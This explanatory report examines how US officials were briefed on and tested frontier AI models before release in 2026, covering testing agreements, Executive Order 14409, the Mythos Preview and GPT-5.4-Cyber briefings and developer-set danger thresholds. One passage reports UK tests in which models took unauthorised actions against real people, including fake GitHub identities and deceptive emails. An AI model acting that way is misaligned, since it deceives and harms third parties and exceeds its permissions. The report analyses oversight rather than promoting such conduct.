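# Government briefings before a frontier AI release, and whether the developer can judge its own model

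## What a pre-release briefing is and the channels it runs through

A pre-release briefing is a meeting or document in which an AI developer tells government officials what an unreleased model can do and how it plans to release it. The developer, also called a "lab", is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. Briefings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, models' ability to find and exploit software flaws has driven most of the recent official interest. A note on US policy by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described models that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old, and could write working attacks for some of them far faster than people can. Both attackers and the defenders of banks, hospitals and government networks want that ability.

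Officials want to hear about such a model before attackers can use it, but the people best able to brief them then work for a company that expects to earn money from the release. Since August 2024, the US government has set up several channels for these conversations: two rounds of testing agreements with developers, then an executive order in June 2026 and a framework that carries it out. Developers take part in all of them voluntarily, at least officially.

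### Briefing, access, testing and permission

Press reports tend to use "review" or "vetting" for four arrangements that give officials very different things.

In a briefing, officials receive the developer's account of its model. They may see test results, a release plan and a list of safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. They don't have to use the model themselves. Anthropic's briefing of officials on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, was this kind of briefing. The developer chooses when to brief officials, which results to show and what to emphasize, and it still makes every decision about the release. Officials may expose a gap by asking a good question, but they cannot find anything the developer has not looked for.

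Pre-release access lets officials try their own requests on the model instead of relying on examples the developer chose. The developer still decides which version they get, which safeguards are on, and when the model goes on sale. In July 2026 Google announced that it had made a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the government before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Such an announcement doesn't establish whether anyone in government tested the model.

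Government testing requires more work from officials, who design, run and score the tests themselves and so get results that the developer did not produce. Testing requires access, but an agency can have access for a month without testing anything. Even after a full round of tests, the developer usually decides what to do about the findings, because the testers can recommend changes but can't order them.

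A developer needs permission to release a product when an official can refuse and make it wait. Drug regulators have this power over new medicines. No US agency has it over AI models in general, and the White House knew that such a power differs from early access when it began drafting an order on the subject. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without any power to block them, according to a New York Times report that Axios relayed in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the administration would need either an existing statute that supports a permit system or a new law from Congress.

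A company that reports having "worked with the government" before a launch may have held a one-hour call, given officials a login or had its model tested for weeks. None of these amounts to an approval. Officials can also delay a release by other means, but that power comes from a different body of law. In June 2026, for example, they used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market.

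### Conflict of interest and the neutral assessor

A woman selling a used car knows it better than any buyer will, but she also gets more money if the buyer thinks well of it. She therefore has a conflict of interest, which is a stake in the outcome that could bias her judgement. The term describes her position, so it applies even if she is entirely honest.

Suppose the buyer pays a mechanic a flat fee to inspect the car. The mechanic will make some mistakes, but he earns the same whether he praises the car or condemns it, so he has no reason to err in favour of a sale. He is a neutral assessor, meaning that his errors do not depend on what he gains from the verdict. A neutral assessor can still lack knowledge or skill. The seller may know about a worn clutch that the mechanic may miss in a half-hour inspection. A mechanic who is hard to please is not necessarily neutral either, since he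 may be looking for faults in the hope of winning the repair work.

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. A mechanic inspecting a car for a buyer is independent in fact if no stake sways his judgment, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect one. The seller's brother might inspect the car fairly, but he would still lack the appearance of independence. A stranger taking a secret commission from the seller would appear independent without being so. Professional rules focus so heavily on appearances in large part because outsiders can check payments, jobs and family ties, but not the mechanic's motives.

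Like a seller, a developer that reports on its own model knows the most about it and gains from a favorable verdict. Only evidence can show how much this biases its reports in practice.

Some organisations that could evaluate a model independently of its developer already exist. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work under long-term government contracts. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from developers, and the federation concludes that they have no stake in the verdict on a given model. That is true with respect to the developer, but these centres depend on the Department of Defense and would look less impartial on a question where the department wants a particular answer.

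### The two testing institutes

The main US body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It took its current name in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order explained in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

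Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, which tests frontier models for the UK government. In July 2026 it ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and key safeguards off. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, including inventing false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

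### The agreements of August 2024 and May 2026

The US institute signed its first two agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The US institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to each company, working closely with the British institute.

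Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. A company that held back a model would break a promise but face no penalty under the agreement. NIST's announcement also gives the institute no say over release dates. Officials gained a standing arrangement for access and testing, so they did not have to negotiate again for every model.

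On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements of the same type with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the new terms to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list what changed. The secretary had by then made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems.

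According to NIST's May announcement, developers frequently give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model for help breaking into a power company's network and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards block that request, but not whether the model could have done the job. Without the safeguards, the same request tests the ability itself, which a determined attacker might reach by tricking the model or stealing a copy of it. A full assessment measures both what the model can do without safeguards and how much of that the safeguards block. Only the developer can supply a version without them, and "frequently" implies that developers sometimes do not.

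The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes, so a developer that deals with CAISI should expect people outside the Commerce Department to see its model.

NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on advanced models that remained unreleased. The total includes tests done both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down. It doesn't show how many launches CAISI had tested in advance, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. The agreements might specify how much access each developer must give, but their texts do not appear to be public.

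### Executive Order 14409

On the day of the May announcement, Axios reported that the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but called off the signing because he was concerned the order would slow American companies. On 2 June he signed a shorter version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

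Accounts differ on whether the review in the abandoned draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review that became a voluntary 30-day one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered the two versions very similar, and the only substantive difference it found was the cut from 90 days to 30. The law firm's account seems more reliable, partly because The Next Web also misdescribes when the 30 days run, but the question can't be settled without the draft itself.

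Section 3 concerns unreleased models. It gave the lead to three departments, with 60 days to act: the Treasury; the Department of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency; and Homeland Security, through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. These three must consult other offices, including the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to matter in the reviews because so much of the government's expertise is there, and by October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described it as playing a role in the framework.

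Under section 3(a) of the order, the lead departments must build a classified benchmarking process to test "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War.

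In the order, "such a determination" could refer to choosing the threshold or to finding that a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists interprets the order as giving the director both powers, and objects that one official sets the standard and then judges models against it with no outside expert to catch a mistake. This is the natural reading, since the order names nobody else to rule on a particular model. The director must consult other officials, which weakens the objection slightly, but they all belong to the same administration.

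The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but wrote mediocre attack code would fall outside section 3. CAISI's agreements do cover biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Order 14409 describes the benchmarking process as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats the threshold as classified too, which the order's text does not say. The difference may matter little in practice, because a pass mark on a secret test means little to anyone who has not seen the test. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules for encryption, by contrast, long used published limits, such as key length in bits, so companies could work out their own duties while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A developer under Order 14409 has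 no equivalent number to look up. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers as they judge "appropriate".

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework that the agencies are to design with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model before the public does. This early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Consulting the government about whether a model is covered comes close to a briefing. The access clause makes government testing possible but doesn't describe any particular test.

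The order's access clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, the protection and use of intellectual property, and nondisclosure. It does not specify who must stay silent or about what. In context, the requirements seem meant to protect the developer, which is giving outsiders access to its model, but an agreement under the clause could also stop the company from describing what officials found. The details are in the framework and whatever agreements the parties sign. If officials leak, the order itself gives the developer little recourse, because section 5(c) says the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

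Under the order, access lasts for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports describe this period differently. Forlini and The Next Web both count the 30 days back from public release, and CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, refers only to the period before companies release their models. Davis Wright Tremaine and the Federation of American Scientists describe the period correctly.

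Suppose a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the text, the government's window opens on 1 September at the earliest and closes on 1 October, before any bank has the model. On the mistaken reading, it would open on 1 November, a month after the partners started using the model. The correct reading gives officials an earlier look, but the window closes two months before the public launch, and section 3 provides no second look if the developer retrains the model or loosens a safeguard in between. Because the text allows "up to" 30 days, a developer that offered only a week would still comply. The order leaves open the case of a developer with no partner stage.

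Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. As written, the section therefore lets a developer decline to take part, or take part and release the model over an official's objection.

Several critics think the text is misleading. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a de facto licensing regime, citing as proof the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later the same month. From the other end of American politics, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". De Mooy argues that developers probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The withdrawal and the limits show that the government can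 stop or slow a release, but they are weaker evidence about the order, because the action against Anthropic rested on export controls, which officials could have used without the order. Davis Wright Tremaine raises a narrower concern, which is easier to defend, that officials might use the early-access period to extract concessions that no rule requires.

Officials also have their own uses for the models. Under Section 2 of the order, CISA is to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools for defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A columnist in Semafor's *View* thought the real point of the framework was to give the government a head start, which might also help with offensive hacking. An agency that wants to use a model has a stake in how it is judged, even if no money is involved.

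### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The 60-day period ended on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went through it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions as saying that the administration was keeping the document private. Companies that were not invited did not know its contents. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires its publication. Asked about this, the official said that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

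What outsiders know of the contents therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, fall outside it, and it disclaims any restriction on them once they are out.
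- During the review, the models sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they will release.

The definition comes from multiple sources, and a person familiar with the briefing separately told Nolan that its key terms are undefined. None of these accounts reproduces the text, so the exact wording is unknown. If the account is accurate, the framework also departs from the order, which uses hacking ability as the test and does not contain the word "closed".

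The line about employees is ambiguous. Nolan takes it to mean the company's own staff, who would then have to stop or limit their use of the new model while the government examined it. That would seriously disrupt a lab whose engineers rely on the model every day. The line could equally refer to government employees, which would fit the order's demand for protection against insider risk. A developer would want this settled in writing before submitting a model.

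The preference for near-final versions means that officials test something close to what the public will get, and further training does not make their results outdated. It also means that they see the model late, when the developer has set a release date and any change is expensive.

Reports differ on who attended. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies", while Nolan's source counted only a handful of firms at the briefing on the framework. Axios mentions more than one meeting, so there may have been several of different sizes. If Forlini is right, being small did not by itself exclude a company. But Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems appear likely to fall outside the framework, and Semafor cites a Politico report that it would cover only the top products of US developers.

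Companies outside the framework complain that they do not know the rules, and they fear what the rules will do to the market. Smaller and open-source labs told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are unsure whether they could submit one for review. Exclusion also helps these companies, because a firm trying to catch up with the leaders avoids a month of government review. Which effect is larger will depend on whether buyers treat a review as a mark of quality, and so far nobody has offered evidence on that. The exclusion is harder to defend on security grounds, because some of the models that worry Washington most are open ones from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the framework does not cover.

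Others object to the secrecy itself. The Cato Institute (2026) listed what the public will not learn, including the criteria, the trusted partners and the companies invited. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants the work done in a civilian agency that people can question. Semafor's columnist was less concerned, arguing that the government has no developed method to hide yet, that companies hold most of the knowledge of AI safety, and that anything the state learns about offensive hacking is worth keeping private. His argument is a reason to withhold test results, but a much weaker reason to withhold which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts and who counts as a trusted partner.

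The framework was in use by September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review. CBS News, which reported his statement, noted that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework document was still unpublished on 13 October. As of early December, no report of its release has come to light, nor has any change to the testing agreements of 2024 and May 2026.

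Newer arrangements exist alongside them. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord, also voluntary, promising internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its terms. Reuters's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the signatories agreed in early December on dates for carrying it out, including the end of 2026 for hiring an external auditor. The accord deals mainly with how companies check themselves, and none of the published milestones concerns the 30-day window.

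## Deciding which model to brief, when and whom

Officials cannot ask about a model they have never heard of, so the developer usually starts the briefing process. Its staff see the first surprising results weeks or months before anyone outside the company. Even under Order 14409, officials depend on the developer to approach them.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, eight weeks before the order. OpenAI took a different approach soon afterwards with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work.

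### The finding that prompts a briefing

According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, the company decided to release it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work, because of the model's hacking ability. Signs of unusual ability during training had worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

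Anthropic said in a footnote that its decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. So Anthropic could apparently have sold the model to everyone without breaking its policy. Another developer with the same test results might have done so, and officials would then have learned of the model's abilities from the developer's customers.

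Waiting for complete results lets a developer give officials firmer numbers, but it leaves them less time than a call at the first signs would. It also risks the news getting out first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about Mythos about two weeks before the launch. After that, any official could read about the model in the press.

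Official reaction is a poor guide to which findings deserve a briefing. In June OpenAI updated a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described the updated model as rivalling Mythos. OpenAI met far less political pushback than Anthropic had. Politics, the release plans or the models themselves might explain the difference, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

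### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

The first public sign of a briefing came on 29 March, nine days before the launch, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026), citing Axios on 10 April, dated the warnings to at least a month earlier. The 29 March report gives no starting date.

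Anthropic itself was vaguer in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the programme of that name, which gave selected organisations the model for defensive work. The company wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, but named no agency and gave no dates. It said governments had an essential role in assessing the national security risks of AI models, and offered to help local, state and federal representatives do so. By then it had picked eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set the price the partners would pay afterwards.

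Company representatives gave reporters more detail:

- An official of the company told Axios, for *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), that it had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and "a broader array of actors". The official would not say whether these included the Pentagon, with which Anthropic was in a legal dispute.
- Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, heard from the company that it had briefed senior officials, including some at CISA and CAISI, before launching Glasswing. The company had also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether the government had accepted.
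- A week after the launch, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) again cited a company official, who this time named CISA and NIST. The three lists are consistent, since CAISI and NIST both belong to Commerce.

The strongest claim came from a spokesperson quoted in heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, who said Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's "full capabilities" before "any external release". The phrase "any external release" is ambiguous because Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. If that early access counts as an external release, the briefings must have begun in March or earlier. But if the phrase refers only to the April launch, the statement would be true even if Anthropic briefed officials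 after giving companies the model.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly confirmed the briefings about a week after the launch. "So absolutely, we talked to them about Mythos," he said, and the company would talk to the government about "the next models as well", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). He argued that the government "has to know about this stuff". In these remarks, he didn't say who had attended the briefings or when they took place.

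### What officials confirmed

The agencies Anthropic named said almost nothing. Spokespeople for CISA and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Axios on launch day, and a week later CISA declined to comment on Mythos. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, did not answer several requests for comment. Some sources declined to discuss the model because of the litigation with Anthropic.

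Officials seem to have known that something was coming. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with technology executives a week before Anthropic released Mythos, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. The call included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and two security firms. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* adds that Vance had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, but it places the call later in April, so it doesn't establish whether that briefing came before the launch.

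Anthropic probably warned some officials before 7 April. Axios reported the warnings while they were still going on, and even officials hostile to the company complained about the tone of the warnings, not a lack of them. The claim that officials heard about the model's full capabilities rests on the company's word. Anthropic has not published the dates of the briefings, the names or ranks of attendees, the material it showed or anything officials asked it to change.

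European authorities were more forthcoming. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that the UK AI Security Institute had published its own evaluation of the model, and that a European Commission spokesman had confirmed talks with Anthropic that covered models not yet released in Europe.

### The White House meeting of 17 April

Ten days after the launch, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Sources told Axios that Bessent joined them. This time both sides confirmed the meeting. The White House called it an "introductory meeting" that was "productive and constructive", and said they had discussed opportunities for collaboration and "the challenges associated with scaling this technology". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) described the last phrase as an apparent reference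 to Mythos, which the quoted statement did not name. The White House also said it would hold similar conversations with other AI companies. President Trump said "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about the meeting.

Anthropic's spokesperson described cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety as shared priorities. Neither statement mentions a decision, a test result or a condition on the model's release. The word "introductory" seems slightly inconsistent with the claim that Anthropic had already briefed senior officials across the government, although it may only mean that this was Amodei's first such meeting with Wiles.

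By then, much of the official interest was in getting access to the model. Agencies had asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees their spending, whether they could use it, and the office replied that it was looking into it. In *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026), one administration official said that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's tools. A second official agreed that the government should evaluate every new model but accused the company of "fear tactics", saying it was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

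That complaint raises a real difficulty, because a warning that a model can break into almost anything is also a strong advertisement to an agency that wants to find holes in its own networks. The warning may still have been true, and the developer could have avoided suspicion entirely only by keeping quiet about a danger it believed in. But it could have discussed risks and access separately, with different people handling each.

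### A talk, a demonstration or access

CISA's experience shows how little a briefing may give an agency. Anthropic said it had briefed CISA by 7 April. Two weeks later the agency still had no access to Mythos, sources told Axios, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, but an official said the White House still had not set clear terms for using the model. For roughly two months, the agency responsible for warning power companies and banks about cyberattacks had to rely on what others told it about Mythos. Anthropic may not be to blame for all of the delay, since CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and the legal dispute complicated every agency's dealings with the company.

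Other officials heard about the model well after its launch. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, mostly on how to defend their systems against attacks by such models, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). On 13 May the company gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration. A committee aide told Government Executive that the demonstration let members see how AI can find software flaws and reason through them (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026).

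Members asked at the session which agencies had the model and why CISA apparently did not. But several of the people best placed to follow up were absent. The absentees listed in CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* include the committee's senior Democrat and both the chairman and senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Committee Democrats were also asking for a separate classified session.

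A demonstration gives officials a more vivid idea of a model than a talk does, but the presenter chooses what they see. The aide left the Mythos session convinced that federal agencies urgently need access to the most advanced American models. In April, members of the same committee had seen a presentation on jailbroken models, whose safeguards users have bypassed. Afterward, Representative August Pfluger called the results "very scary" and asked for guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The sessions covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but an official who watches a model find flaws for defenders would do well to ask to see it misused too.

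Officials can also hear about a model from other officials. Senator Mark Warner said that he and Senator Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, got their Mythos briefing from General Joshua Rudd, the director of the NSA. Rudd had no product to sell, and his agency was using the model, so it did not have to depend entirely on Anthropic's account.

### GPT-5.4-Cyber, Congress and the allies

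OpenAI briefed a wider audience, and later in the process. In April, the week after it rolled out GPT-5.4-Cyber, it demonstrated the model in Washington to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government, most of them responsible for day-to-day tasks. Government applicants had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers to join Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme through which OpenAI supplies defenders with versions that have looser safeguards. At the event, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company hoped to work with departments to choose the most important uses. This account comes from Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

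That same week OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could be vetted and sign up. It was also working to get access for US state governments. OpenAI told allied officials about a new capability in these briefings, but its stated aim was to enrol users.

Both companies also briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions on 23 April. An aide told Axios that the sessions covered the new models, what they meant for critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had held several other briefings for House and Senate committees that week and one for the White House. Anthropic described its session as part of its regular contact with congressional staff. Someone on the government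 side confirmed these meetings, unlike the agency briefings before the Mythos launch. Separate sessions let each company discuss confidential details without a competitor present, and let staff compare two accounts that neither company could adjust to the other's.

The developer still decides for each model whether to include allied governments, and a past briefing or test does not entitle an ally to one for the next model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested its predecessor. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies including Anthropic.

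### Tests of timing and audience

Three questions help to judge a briefing like these, whether from inside or outside.

Companies usually give a model's launch date, but the release decision may come weeks earlier, so the launch date doesn't show whether a briefing came before or after the decision. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had first given Mythos Preview to a smaller group. "The feedback was overwhelmingly clear to us," he said. "We then decided to launch it this way." He did not say whether the group included any officials. The decision therefore fell between late February and 7 April, and the first briefing seems to have fallen in the same period, but nobody has published which came first. A developer could make the order clear by recording both dates and giving them to the officials it briefs.

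No federal agency had general authority to block an AI release in April, so any influence had to be informal. There is no public evidence that officials altered the Mythos launch, but they did try to limit access afterwards. By the end of the month the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more organisations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reported reason was a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing the additions with the government. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners. Officials may have won a delay or dropped their objection after talks, or Anthropic may have gone ahead despite it.

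Officials also need people who can act on what they hear. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time" unless staff turn the results of meetings into policy and check them with operators. A month after the launch, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described the White House as "scrambling" to understand what Mythos could do. This suggests that the early warnings had not gone far enough or had not reached enough capable people.

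An official at a briefing may be a possible regulator, a possible customer, or both. A regulator wants to know what could go wrong if many people had the model, and a customer wants to know what it would do for their own agency and when they can have it. In April the Treasury was seeking access to Mythos and the NSA was already using it, and in June Order 14409 gave both a leading part in reviewing models. Some officials also promoted Mythos. By mid-April, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, had encouraged large banks to use it to look for flaws, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Cyber Daily.

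| Briefing | Timing | What officials could still affect | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: CISA, CAISI and others | Before launch, by Anthropic's account; unknown relative to the decision | Possibly the launch, by persuasion | Both |
| Mythos Preview: White House, 17 April | Ten days after launch | Wider access and federal use | Both |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber: about 50 federal cyber staff | A week after rollout | Mainly their own agencies' use | Customers |
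| Both companies: House committee staff, 23 April | After both launches | Later laws and oversight | Possible regulators |
| Mythos Preview: House committee members, 13 May | Five weeks after launch | Later laws and oversight | Possible regulators |

Only the first row describes a possible pre-release briefing in the strict sense, and it also has the least public evidence from the government's side. The GPT-5.4-Cyber event was closer to a product demonstration for government users. It is reasonable for a company to hold such events, and defenders need them, but OpenAI could not fairly cite this one as evidence that officials had reviewed the model before release. OpenAI may have briefed more senior officials before the rollout, though no published account describes such a meeting.

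## Preparing the evidence that officials will see

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. Few officials will read a document that long before a briefing, so they mostly hear a conclusion, such as that a model is above or below a threshold for dangerous ability. The developer sets that threshold, chooses the tests and the version of the model to test, decides how hard to try to draw out the ability, scores the attempts, and selects the results to present. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, even if every number is accurate.

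### Writing the threshold

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks. A model reaches "Critical", the top level for hacking, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

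OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, said the company now believed it did. The later claim needed evidence that Astra had Critical capabilities, whereas a lack of reassuring evidence was enough for the earlier one.

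The main evidence came from tests by OpenAI's own experts, in which Astra built working attacks on a browser and an operating system. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its tests. The framework doesn't specify a number for "many" or define "hardened", so a reader could use the same results to argue that Astra did not meet the threshold. OpenAI's decision to apply the label seems reasonable as a precaution, but it required considerable judgement.

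Anthropic sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds this hard to establish with full confidence, and judges that the model falls short of CB-2.

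Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 card, according to the change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). A model met the old threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model meets the new one if it can substitute for specialists, and the weapons covered are those with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold therefore requires more help from the model but less severe damage.

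Anthropic set out both versions in its May card for Claude Opus 4.8. It called the change a clarification and argued that its reasons for clearing earlier models held under either wording. That argument is harder to make for Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks can probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. This sounds a lot like significant help, so whether the model would have crossed the old threshold depends on how much damage those weapons could do.

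Anthropic called its judgement that the model was below CB-2 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models, and added filters on advanced biology to Fable 5, the version of the same model for general sale. An official who heard only "below CB-2" would not know about the uncertainty or the filters.

### Choosing the tests

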